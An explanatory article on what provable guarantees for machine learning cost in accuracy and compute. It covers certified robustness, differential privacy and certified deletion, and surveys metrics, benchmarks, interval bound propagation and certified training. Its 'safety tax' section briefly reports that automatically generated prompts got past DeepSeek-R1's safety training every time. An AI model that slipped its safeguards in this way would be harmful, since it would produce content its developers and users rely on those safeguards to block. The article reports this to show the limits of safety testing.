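# The Capability Cost of Provable Safety Guarantees, and How It Has Changed

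## What is a provable guarantee, and why might it cost capability?

In machine learning, a provable guarantee is a mathematical statement about a model that holds against every attack within stated assumptions, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best-developed guarantees are that small changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer, that no single training record influenced the model much, and that a deleted record has left no detectable trace. So far, each of these has either reduced accuracy or required extra computing power and data. This is the guarantee's capability cost. It was high for the first methods in the 2010s, has changed since, and directly affects who uses the guarantees.

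### Three promises about one classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The hospital would like to promise that slightly altering an X-ray's pixels will not change the network's answer, that nobody can infer a patient's scan from the network, and that when a patient withdraws a scan, the network will be as if it had never been trained on that scan.

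The promise about pixels is a promise of stability. In the definition that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a classifier f is stable at an input x, within a radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most r.

Distance can mean the largest change to any one pixel (L-infinity) or the Euclidean length of the change (L2). A common L-infinity radius is 0.031, which lets an attacker shift every pixel at once by about 3 percent of the brightness range. The definition applies to one input at a time. A network may be stable at one patient's scan but not at the next, so researchers report the share of test images that pass.

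For the promise about patients, the standard tool is differential privacy. Take a training procedure M, with all its random choices, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in exactly one record. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, state the condition, which must hold for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes:

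Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon caps a likelihood ratio. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and wants to find out whether one patient's scan was also in the training data. He examines the trained network and works out how much likelier this result is with the scan than without it. If delta is zero, that ratio cannot exceed e^ε, whatever method he uses. If he starts at even odds, he can end up at most 73 percent sure when epsilon is 1, 95 percent sure when it is 3, and 99.97 percent sure when it is 8. Mokhtari and colleagues propose 1, 3, 5 and 8 as standard values for comparing methods, so at the upper end of the usual range the theorem alone rules out little. Known attacks tend to do much worse than the cap allows, but the evidence for this comes from testing rather than the theorem.

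Delta is a small allowance for failure. Researchers set it far below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen scan would satisfy the inequality with epsilon at zero and delta equal to that fraction.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, holds 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about three and a half per patient. If each image is a record, the cap for a patient with three images is e^(3ε) instead of e^ε.

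The promise about withdrawal compares the network after deletion with one that the hospital might have trained without the scan. Training involves random choices, so there is no single such network, only a probability distribution over them. Write A for the training procedure, U for the deletion procedure and z for the withdrawn scan. Deletion is exact if U's output has the same distribution as A's output on the data without z. It is certified if the two distributions are merely close:

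Pr[U(A(D), D, z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without z) ∈ S] + δ,

and likewise with the two probabilities exchanged. The resemblance to differential privacy is no accident. If training was already private with a small epsilon, the hospital can leave the network alone after one withdrawal and still meet the condition.

Anyone with a finished network's weights can try to verify its stability, but inspecting the weights can't confirm privacy or deletion, because those are properties of procedures. Those guarantees depend entirely on the written proof and on code that matches it. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously easy to have bugs" in privacy proofs, and their public leaderboard lists every new result as unverified until someone has reproduced it and checked the argument.

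### Why testing was not enough

The obvious alternative to proving stability is to attack the network and see what happens. Attackers usually use the gradient to work out how to nudge each pixel to push the network towards a wrong answer. Many early defences looked strong because they made the gradient unusable, for instance by passing the image through a filter with no usable derivative. The misleading images still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them.

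Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine unproven defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on spoiled gradients. To get around the filters, they ran the image through the filter as normal but treated it as doing nothing when computing the gradient. With this and similar methods, they broke six defences completely and one partly. Without extra training on attacked images, the six kept 0 to 9 percent accuracy under attack. One of the other two defences was adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. It kept 47 percent accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

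Researchers then began to test their defences against attacks designed for them, but these tests also missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, which suggests that passing a standard set of attacks cannot prove a defence secure. Athalye and colleagues had already pointed out that an attacker needs only one success, so a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

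A proof can meet that burden because it covers all the altered images at once. One way to get such a proof is to design the network so that its list of output scores never moves further, in Euclidean distance, than the input does. If "enlarged" leads "normal" by 0.7, an attacker has to close that gap, which takes an input change of length at least 0.7 divided by the square root of two, or about 0.49. Every image closer to the original than that gets the same answer.

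Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right with a proof that no change to the image within the stated radius would alter its answer. Empirical robustness is accuracy under the strongest known attacks, with no proof that stronger ones will fail.

Suppose the hospital's network reads 90 of 100 test scans correctly, the best attacks flip 25 of those, and a verification program proves 50 of them stable. Standard accuracy is then 90 percent, empirical robustness 65 percent and certified accuracy 50 percent. Each of the remaining 15 scans is either stable, but the program is too imprecise to prove it, or fragile, but no attack has flipped it yet. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks as overestimating a network's robustness and proofs as underestimating it.

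Certified accuracy may be low because the network is fragile or because the proof is loose. Loose proofs are hard to avoid because deciding stability exactly is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computation becomes unmanageable as the network grows. When the proof is loose, a better proof technique can raise certified accuracy without changing the network's weights.

### Where the cost comes from

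An ordinary classifier uses any feature of the image that helps predict the label. Some features are plain, like the outline of the heart, while others may be faint, such as a slight texture that spans thousands of pixels but changes each by less than the radius. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to the radius can erase that texture or add it to a healthy scan. A classifier that is stable within the radius therefore cannot base its diagnosis on the texture, however well the texture predicts the diagnosis on unaltered scans. Standard accuracy falls to the extent that the faint features held information the plain ones lacked. Requiring a proof can reduce accuracy further. Ordinary networks are hard to verify, as Li and colleagues explain, so developers train networks to suit the proof method, and a network that is easy to verify may not be the one that fits the data best.

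Private training reduces accuracy because it must limit and obscure what the model learns from each record. DP-SGD, the usual method, limits how much any one example can change the weights, then adds random noise. The noise does not shrink when data is scarce, so it obscures more of the signal in a small dataset. Mokhtari and colleagues passed over most public collections of retinal photographs because many had fewer than 100 images, and they did not expect private training to work on so few. The loss is greatest for rare cases. If a condition appears in only one training scan, and networks trained without that scan would recognise the condition 10 percent of the time, then with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, the privacy inequality limits recognition to about 27 percent with the scan included. The limit is necessary because a network that reliably learned from that one scan would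 also reveal that the scan was in the training data.

The simplest way to guarantee deletion is to discard the network and retrain it without the scan. The guarantee then doesn't reduce accuracy, but retraining takes the computing power of a full training run, perhaps at every request. To avoid that, a developer can arrange training in advance so that each record affects only part of the system, which leaves each part with less data to learn from. Or the developer can adjust the finished weights and add noise to hide any remaining trace of the scan. Any accuracy the network loses merely from having one scan fewer is due to the withdrawal, and only further losses are due to the guarantee.

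### "Alignment tax" and "safety tax"

AI researchers call a cost of this general sort an *alignment tax*, though they coined the term with a different problem in mind. The earliest use that Wiktionary records is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users intend. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. When Christiano (2019) posted the talk as *AI alignment landscape*, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety". In 2017, Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* had already described such a cost in terms of time. Readers could vote on whether a careful project would need at least 50 percent longer, or two years longer, than a project that cut every corner.

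The term "alignment tax" soon took on a narrower, measurable sense. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave language models of various sizes a long prompt of polite and helpful conversations, then tested them on programming problems. The prompt made the small models perform worse and the two largest perform better. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the term for the losses on reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks after they trained a model on human preferences. They greatly reduced those losses by mixing some of the original training objective back in.

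The first use of "safety tax" is harder to trace. Economists modelling races between AI developers had used it by February 2023, and credited it to Christiano. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* treats the two terms as synonyms, covering developers' time and extra compute as well as lost performance. In work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, the term's current sense comes mostly from Huang, Hu and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025). They further trained one such model on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. Average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 63.4 to 32.5 percent when the responses were curt refusals, and to 56.3 percent when they contained longer reasoning. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4 to 0.8 percent with the curt refusals, but only to 30.8 percent with the longer responses. *SAVeR²* (2026)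 formally defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop.

These figures come from safety training, which doesn't provide a provable guarantee. Huang and colleagues measured harmfulness on 1,000 test questions, and a score of 0.8 percent guarantees nothing about the next question, especially if an attacker has written it carefully. They cite a report that automatically generated prompts got past DeepSeek-R1's safeguards every time, although its developer had included a stage of safety training. When refusal training damages a model's reasoning, better data or a better training method may repair the damage, as Ouyang and colleagues' remedy did for much of the loss they measured. With a provable guarantee, some of the loss may follow from the guarantee itself, as the example of the single rare scan illustrates,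 and no training method can remove that part.

Both costs can discourage developers from adopting a safety technique. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and does little harm to general capabilities, and there is no obvious reason why this would not apply to techniques with proofs.

### What the guarantees leave uncovered

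A certificate of stability does not show that the answer is right. If the hospital's network confidently calls an enlarged heart normal, Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate ensures only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy also checks correctness on a test set, where the correct labels are known, but a new patient's image has no such label. The certificate also applies only within its radius and under its chosen measure of distance. A rotated image, or one from a different make of scanner, can differ from the original by far more than any pixel budget and still look ordinary to a radiologist.

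Differential privacy limits what the network reveals about any one record, but does not otherwise constrain what the network does. A private classifier can miss disease more often in one group of patients than in another, and a private language model can give dangerous advice. A private network can also expose facts about a patient that do not depend on that patient's record. If the training data shows that a certain shadow usually means heart failure, anyone who obtains a patient's X-ray showing that shadow can infer that the patient probably has heart failure, even if the patient never contributed a scan. Deletion is similarly limited because it removes only the influence of the record the hospital names. If another scan of the same patient remains in the data, it still influences the network.

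## How can the cost be measured so that different years are comparable?

A guarantee's capability cost is the difference in capability between a model with the guarantee and one without it. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, and two models can be close on one measure but far apart on another. The result depends even more on which model without the guarantee is used for comparison.

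### Five measures

Write A_g for the accuracy of the model with the guarantee and A_b for the accuracy of the baseline, both in percent. The accuracy gap, in percentage points, is

gap = A_b − A_g.

It is easy to read, but it treats every point alike. Going from 60 to 62 percent removes a twentieth of a model's errors, while going from 97 to 99 percent removes two-thirds of them. The error ratio takes this into account:

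error ratio = (100 − A_g) / (100 − A_b).

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained private classifiers on two large photograph datasets, Places365 and ImageNet. Privacy lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 55.1 percent on Places365 and from 88.5 to 86.7 percent on ImageNet. The drops are nearly the same, 1.9 and 1.8 points, but privacy multiplied the error rate by 1.04 on Places365 and by 1.16 on ImageNet. This ratio can mislead when the baseline is almost perfect. A drop from 99.9 to 99.7 percent triples the errors but adds only two mistakes per thousand images.

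Some of the cost is in computing power. The compute ratio is

compute ratio = C_g(a) / C_b(a),

where C(a) is the least training compute with which a method reaches accuracy a. Measuring this properly takes many training runs, so it is easier to report how much slower each step is. De and colleagues found that one private update of a mid-sized network took about nine times as long as an ordinary update. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, put a full pass through the data at 10 to 30 times as long. Private training also needs more passes to reach its best accuracy, so these figures understate the compute ratio. If the private model never reaches accuracy a, the ratio does not exist.

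The compute ratio also leaves out work after training. In *CTBENCH*, using a single graphics card, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) took about ten hours to train one small image classifier and about three days to certify its answers on the test images.

The data ratio has the same form:

data ratio = N_g(a) / N_b(a),

where N(a) is the smallest number of training examples with which a method reaches accuracy a. It hides where the examples come from. A hospital may have no way to collect ten times as many scans, while ten times as many public photographs may cost it almost nothing. The people in those photographs get no privacy guarantee.

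Finally, there is the number of years by which guaranteed models trail ordinary ones:

lag = t_g(a) − t_b(a),

where t(a) is the year in which a model of that kind first reached accuracy a. Google's VaultGemma, a privately trained language model, has a lag of about five years. The number is vivid, but it depends on how fast ordinary models were improving at the time. The same accuracy gap becomes a long lag in a slow period and a short one in a fast period. The lag also ignores resources. One of De and colleagues' private models was more accurate than ResNet-50, a popular ordinary network from 2016, which suggests a lag of at most six years at that level. But the private model had first learned from four billion other images.

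A certified network has two accuracies: standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share it provably classifies correctly under every change allowed to an attacker. Mao and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, allowing an attacker to change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. With ordinary training, the network's standard accuracy was 91.3 percent. With MTL-IBP, a method that trains the network to be provably stable, its standard accuracy was 78.8 percent and its certified accuracy was 64.4 percent. The capability cost is the loss of about 12.5 points in standard accuracy, while certified accuracy measures how much of the guarantee was achieved.

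Certified and standard accuracy can move in opposite directions. When Mao and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP, certified accuracy rose from the published 63.2 percent to 64.4 percent, but standard accuracy fell from 80.1 percent to 78.8 percent. The retuned version would rank higher by certified accuracy, even though its capability cost increased.

### A worked example from 2022

In De and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the accuracy lost to privacy depends heavily on which non-private model is used for comparison. They pretrained a large network without privacy on JFT-4B, an internal collection of four billion labelled images, after removing near-copies of ImageNet pictures. They then trained the network's last layer with DP-SGD, treating ImageNet as the private data. At an epsilon of 8, the network reached 86.7 percent accuracy. The same pretrained network reached 88.5 percent without privacy,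 and the best non-private model at the time reached 91.0 percent.

| Private model | Compared with | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 8, pretrained: 86.7% | Same network without privacy: 88.5% | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| Epsilon 8, pretrained: 86.7% | Best ordinary model: 91.0% | 4.3 | 1.48 |
| Epsilon 0.5, pretrained: 83.8% | Same network without privacy: 88.5% | 4.7 | 1.41 |
| Epsilon 8, no pretraining: 32.4% | Best ordinary model: 91.0% | 58.6 | 7.51 |

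The gap of 1.8 points is the closest measure of the accuracy lost to privacy itself. De and colleagues trained the ordinary version with a different optimiser and stronger regularisation, so the baseline isn't perfectly matched, but the network and the pretraining images are the same. The gap of 4.3 points measures how much accuracy someone would have given up in 2022 by using this private model instead of the best one available. Of those 4.3 points, 2.5 are the difference between two ordinary models and have nothing to do with privacy.

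The result without pretraining comes from a smaller network that learned only from ImageNet. Its epsilon is the same, so each ImageNet photograph has the same formal protection, but its accuracy is 54.3 points lower than the pretrained model's. Comparing this network with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to privacy, because that model was larger and had learned from far more data. A matched baseline would be the same small network, trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

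### How a trend can mislead

If a private method stays the same for three years while ordinary models improve by three points, its gap to the best model grows by three points, even though privacy reduces accuracy no more than before. A weak baseline, by contrast, makes new methods look better than they are. Mao and colleagues found that researchers working on certified training had consistently under-tuned the older methods they compared theirs with. In the published figures for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a 2021 method had about 8.2 percent more certified errors than the newest methods at a large radius. When Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods with equal care, the difference fell to 2.5 percent. But on CIFAR-10, at the smaller radius of 2/255, the best new method still certified 64.4 percent of the images, against 56.0 percent for the retuned older one.

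Changing the strength of the guarantee has an even larger effect. The MTL-IBP method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 64.4 to 35.4 percent when the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255. With privacy, a developer can also hold accuracy steady and use more computing power to lower epsilon. Google Research's *Applying Differential Privacy to Large Scale Image Classification* reports that increasing both the batch size and the number of passes 64-fold on ImageNet reduced epsilon from 980 million to 67,000. Accuracy stayed at about 57 percent, so a chart of accuracy alone would not show the change. Neither epsilon offers meaningful protection, but the same trade is available at smaller values.

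The same epsilon may represent different levels of protection, depending on which datasets the proof compares. Some proofs compare two datasets that differ by one extra record, while others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) note in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* that replacement guarantees typically need about twice as much noise. A paper that switches to the extra-record definition can therefore report better accuracy at the same epsilon.

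An accuracy gain from new public data can be mistaken for one from a better private algorithm. Before De and colleagues' work, the best accuracy from private fine-tuning on ImageNet was 47.8 percent, at an epsilon of 10, with a model pretrained on Places365. De and colleagues pretrained a network on 300 million images, trained only its last layer privately, and reached 75.4 percent at an epsilon of 8. They also changed the network and the training recipe, so not all of the 27.6-point gain can be credited to privacy research. Much of it probably came from pretraining on a larger and more varied set of images, to which the guarantee didn't apply.

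The reported epsilon can improve even when the model has not changed. DP-SGD relies on a privacy accountant, a program that calculates an upper bound on epsilon from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of training steps. If an old accountant gives 8 for a training run and a tighter one gives 6 for the same run, the result looks better, but the model's weights and accuracy are identical. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of progress. The developer can now prove a stronger guarantee about the same model, which is a real gain. However, accountants for DP-SGD have become essentially exact, so they leave little room for further improvement of this kind.

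A stronger verifier can also prove stability on more images for the same network. Mao and colleagues checked their MTL-IBP network with three methods. The simplest tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, layer by layer, and it certified 0.62 percent of the test images. A method that adds linear bounds certified 23.31 percent. The most thorough, which splits hard cases into smaller ones until it settles them or runs out of time, certified 64.41 percent. For a network trained to suit the simplest method, the three figures were 54.22, 54.57 and 55.99 percent. The choice of verifier therefore determines which network looks better. If a year-by-year chart changed verifiers halfway, it would mix gains from better verification with gains from better networks.

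Errors in the proofs can also distort the trend. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random. Most code instead shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches, which is faster. Developers commonly use shuffling but report the epsilon calculated for random sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that the two procedures can differ substantially in privacy.

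Annamalai and colleagues measured the difference by attacking trained models. They ran the training many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without it, and had an attacker guess whether the record was included. The attacker's error rates give a lower limit on the true epsilon. For a small network with a stated epsilon of 1, this limit was 3.46 with batches of 100 records, so the stated guarantee was false. With batches of 1,000 it was 0.96, so the attack found no violation.

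De and colleagues also assumed random draws in their privacy accounting, although their code shuffled the data, as they acknowledge. Nobody has therefore proved their epsilon of 8 for the procedure they ran. The error may well be small, because their best ImageNet models used batches of 262,144 images, and the violations that Annamalai and colleagues found were often visible only with small batches and strong attackers. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, have since introduced a practical way to do the random draws at scale. Comparisons between years can still mislead, because a newer model with a correct guarantee may score lower than an older one whose guarantee was overstated.

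Reported privacy totals seldom include the privacy loss from tuning. To find good settings, developers train many trial models on the private data, and choosing the best of them reveals a little more about the records. De and colleagues state that their epsilon does not include this loss. Reported improvements can also be due to luck. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 private-training techniques that had each been reported as setting a record. All 11 gave consistent results under their original conditions, but only 7 fully achieved the reported improvement with other datasets or networks. Some of the papers behind the techniques that fell short had relied on a single training run.

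Certified training has the same problem, since earlier papers reported the best of three runs for each method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the published figures for three leading methods differ by at most 0.4 points. When Mao and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the results for two of the three methods varied by about that much or more, so the published order is weak evidence of which is best.

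A benchmark may also have little in common with the task a developer cares about. De and colleagues combined five training techniques and raised private accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8 to 79.7 percent. Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same techniques on chest X-rays and retinal photographs, with mixed results. Results with public pretraining may look especially good on everyday photographs, because the public images resemble the private ones.

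### The leaderboards and CTBench

Three tools make comparisons easier. Li and colleagues run a leaderboard for certified robustness, with a separate table for each dataset, distance measure and radius. Most entries are deterministic, so the proof never certifies a fragile image. The rest are probabilistic and must have at least 99.9 percent confidence to be included. The figures are each paper's own, and the tables mix methods that used extra data with methods that didn't. Because the leaderboard omits standard accuracy, it shows how much robustness researchers have certified but not how much accuracy they gave up for it. Li and colleagues also tested more than 20 approaches with one set of software, although Mao and colleagues consider those results outdated. In those tests, the best certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 was 51 percent, while later methods passed 62 percent.

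Mao and colleagues designed CTBench to remove differences in tuning and software. It puts six certified-training methods into one library, tunes each one, uses each to train the same seven-layer network, and applies the same verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It also reports standard accuracy and the accuracy of an ordinary version of the network, so readers can calculate the capability cost directly. It covers only deterministic proofs against per-pixel changes, and its datasets consist of small images.

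Mokhtari and colleagues' leaderboard compares privately trained image classifiers at standard epsilons from 1 to 8, so readers don't have to decide whether 90 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 1 is better than 95 percent at an epsilon of 2. It fixes delta by a similar rule. According to the site's *FAQ*, each dataset has separate tables for models trained without public data, models pretrained on ImageNet, models pretrained on one large web collection, and models pretrained on any data. Each entry lists the privacy accountant used and whether anyone has verified the result.

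The leaderboard also includes models that never trained on the private data, with an epsilon of zero. A private model that scores lower than one of these gained nothing from the private records. The site depends on volunteers and can fall out of date. Its table for ImageNet without public data lists only De and colleagues' 32.4 percent, but Bao and Bindschaedler cite a later result of 39.2 percent at the same epsilon. The site also does not list a matched ordinary model beside each private one, so readers have to find the baseline in the original paper.

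### Rules for comparing years

Together, these problems suggest some working rules:

1. Measure the cost against a matched baseline wherever one exists. Give the distance to the best ordinary model separately, with its date.
2. State both accuracies as well as the gap, so that readers can work out the error ratio. For stability, give standard and certified accuracy together.
3. Draw a trend only through results with the same dataset and the same guarantee. For stability this means the same distance measure and radius, and for privacy the same epsilon, a comparable delta and the same definition of a record.
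4. Keep models with public pretraining apart from models without it, and name the public data.
5. If only the accountant or the verifier has changed, credit the improvement to the proof and not to the training method.
6. Treat differences smaller than the variation between repeated runs as ties, and give more weight to results that other researchers have reproduced.
7. Report compute alongside accuracy, including the time spent on certification and, where anyone has recorded it, on tuning.

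## What do exact proofs against small pixel changes cost?

Stability under small changes to every pixel is the guarantee with the longest record of comparable results. Researchers have measured it on CIFAR-10 since 2018, mostly by letting each pixel change by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of the brightness range. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy of a single network rose from 53.9 percent in 2018 to 65.1 percent in 2026. At 8/255, it rose from 21.8 percent to about 40 percent by 2022, but only with a special architecture. Ordinary networks had reached 35.8 percent by 2026. All these figures come from deterministic proofs, not probabilistic ones.

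### Interval bound propagation

The way to get such a proof with the least computation is to replace every number in the network with a range. If a pixel has brightness 0.5 and an attacker can change it by 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time, so that each neuron's range is certain to contain every value the neuron could take.

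Write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs go because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction does the most damage. Most of the networks in this section then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. For that step, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the range.

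A toy network takes two pixels as input, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and has two hidden neurons, A and B. Its output is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class. An attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1.

1. The pixels range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. Neuron A computes x₁ + x₂. Its centre is 0.9 and its radius 0.2, so it ranges from 0.7 to 1.1, and the ReLU changes nothing.
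3. Neuron B computes x₁ − x₂. Its centre is 0.1 and its radius 0.2, so it ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. After the ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.3.
4. The lead is A − B − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, and its highest is 1.1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.6.

The lead might be negative, so IBP can't certify the image. The image is in fact stable, because the true lead stays between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so it combines A's minimum with B's maximum, even though A reaches its minimum only when x₁ is 0.4 and B reaches its maximum only when x₁ is 0.6. The input ranges were 0.2 wide, and IBP's range for the lead is 0.7 wide, when the true width is 0.4. In a deeper network, this excess can build up at every layer.

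### Complete verification

An exact verifier avoids the error by working through each case separately. In the toy network, the difficulty is that neuron B's input might be positive or negative. If it is positive or zero, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the lead simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If it is negative, B outputs zero, and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The lead is positive in both cases, so the verifier certifies the image.

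This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a quick lower bound on the lead, and if the bound isn't positive, it splits the problem on an undecided neuron and tries again in each half. It stops when every case has a positive bound or when it finds an image that changes the answer. The method is complete, meaning it would settle every image given unlimited time.

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce more than a billion. No shortcut is likely to work for all networks, because the problem is NP-hard. Neurons can imitate logic gates, so one can turn a logical puzzle into a network that is unstable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast and exact would solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Approximation is hard too, as Li and colleagues explain, because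 no fast method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the true stable radius unless P equals NP.

In practice, researchers set a time limit and count any image not settled by then as uncertified. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first attacked each image, then tried interval bounds, then tighter bounds, and used branch and bound only on the images still unsettled, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certifying their CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took about three days, but much of that time may be unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and found the same set of best networks. For one method, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

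### Why looser bounds train better networks

Even a complete verifier certifies few images on a network that was not trained for certification. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran branch and bound on networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training). These networks withstood strong attacks on 73 percent of CIFAR-10 test images for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and on 42 percent for changes of up to 8/255. On the first 500 images, the verifier certified 1.2 percent at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

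Certified training deals with this by putting the bound into the training objective. At each step, the program computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead, then adjusts the weights to raise it. Training with a looser bound can produce higher certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound is closer to the truth. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with five different bounds. The network trained with intervals, the loosest bound, had a certified accuracy of 86.8 percent. The tightest bound, CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, led to only 70.2 percent.

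They also proved that with perfect training, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse. The fault must therefore lie in the training process, which follows gradients. They identified two properties that interfere with it:

- **Discontinuity.** For an undecided neuron, CROWN picks one of two lower lines, depending on whether the neuron's range extends further above or below zero. A tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the bound jump, and the gradient gives no warning of the jump.
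- **Sensitivity.** Some tight bounds depend on the weights in a complicated way, so a gradient computed at one point is a poor guide to what happens a short step away.

Intervals have neither problem. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter bounds to improve one property, they often made another worse.

Training on intervals also changes the network so that intervals closely bound its outputs, which is why plain intervals did almost as well as the complete verifier on Mao and colleagues' interval-trained network. But the training that made this network so easy to verify also lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 67.5 percent, about 24 points below the ordinary version.

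### From convex bounds to robust teachers

The early methods used tight bounds. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, 2017) enclosed all the outputs an attacker could cause in a convex shape, then trained the network so that even the worst point in the shape would get the right label. The computation grew with the square of the number of hidden neurons, which ruled out large networks. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) estimated part of the bound with random projections, so the computation grew only in proportion to the number of neurons. Its best single networks had certified accuracies of 53.9 percent at 2/255 and 21.8 percent at 8/255.

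Their abstract reports a lower provable error for 2/255, 36.4 percent, which is a certified accuracy of 63.6 percent. That figure appears to come from cascades, in which several networks work in sequence. Cascades certify more images but make more mistakes on unaltered ones. If the series started from that figure, certified accuracy would have risen by less than two percentage points in eight years, and most of the progress would be in standard accuracy.

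Interval training, which came soon afterwards, starts with the ordinary objective and gradually shifts to the interval bound while the radius grows. The original version, by Sven Gowal and colleagues, raised certified accuracy at 8/255 to 32.0 percent, but at 2/255 it reached only 50.0 percent, less than the convex bounds. By 2021, better starting weights and regularisation had raised certified accuracy to 35.0 percent at 8/255 and 52.9 percent at 2/255.

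The next improvement came from accepting bounds that are sometimes wrong during training. SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions", first attacks the image to find a damaging point, then runs intervals over a small box around that point. Small boxes widen less, so the network has to give up less accuracy to keep them under control. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but blends two losses. In the notation of *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), where it first appeared, the blend is

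L = (1 − α) × L_adv + α × L_ver.

L_adv, the loss on an attacked image, can underestimate the worst-case loss, while L_ver, the loss computed from intervals, is an upper bound on it. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves training smoothly from pure adversarial training to pure interval training. With SABR and MTL-IBP, a low training loss does not prove the network robust, because training may not have covered the whole allowed region. The proof comes from a complete verifier that checks the full radius after training.

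The two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design already trained adversarially. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher's features, the numbers just before the last layer, with those of the new network, called the student. It penalises the student when an attack or the interval bounds move its features far from the teacher's features on the clean image. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 percent and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4 percent.

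AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares only the final class probabilities. Write T(x) for the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and S(x_adv) for the student's on an attacked version. The loss is

L = (1 − α) × KL(T(x) ‖ S(x_adv)) + α × L_IBP.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. L_IBP is the interval loss for the student. The proof doesn't involve the teacher, so a bad teacher can make the student less accurate but can't invalidate its certificates.

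The mixing weight α sets how much training emphasises provability. As Melis and colleagues lowered it on a harder dataset, standard accuracy and resistance to attacks improved. Certified accuracy also improved at first, because the student classified more images correctly, but then fell sharply as the student became too hard to verify. The best value depends heavily on the radius. They used 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

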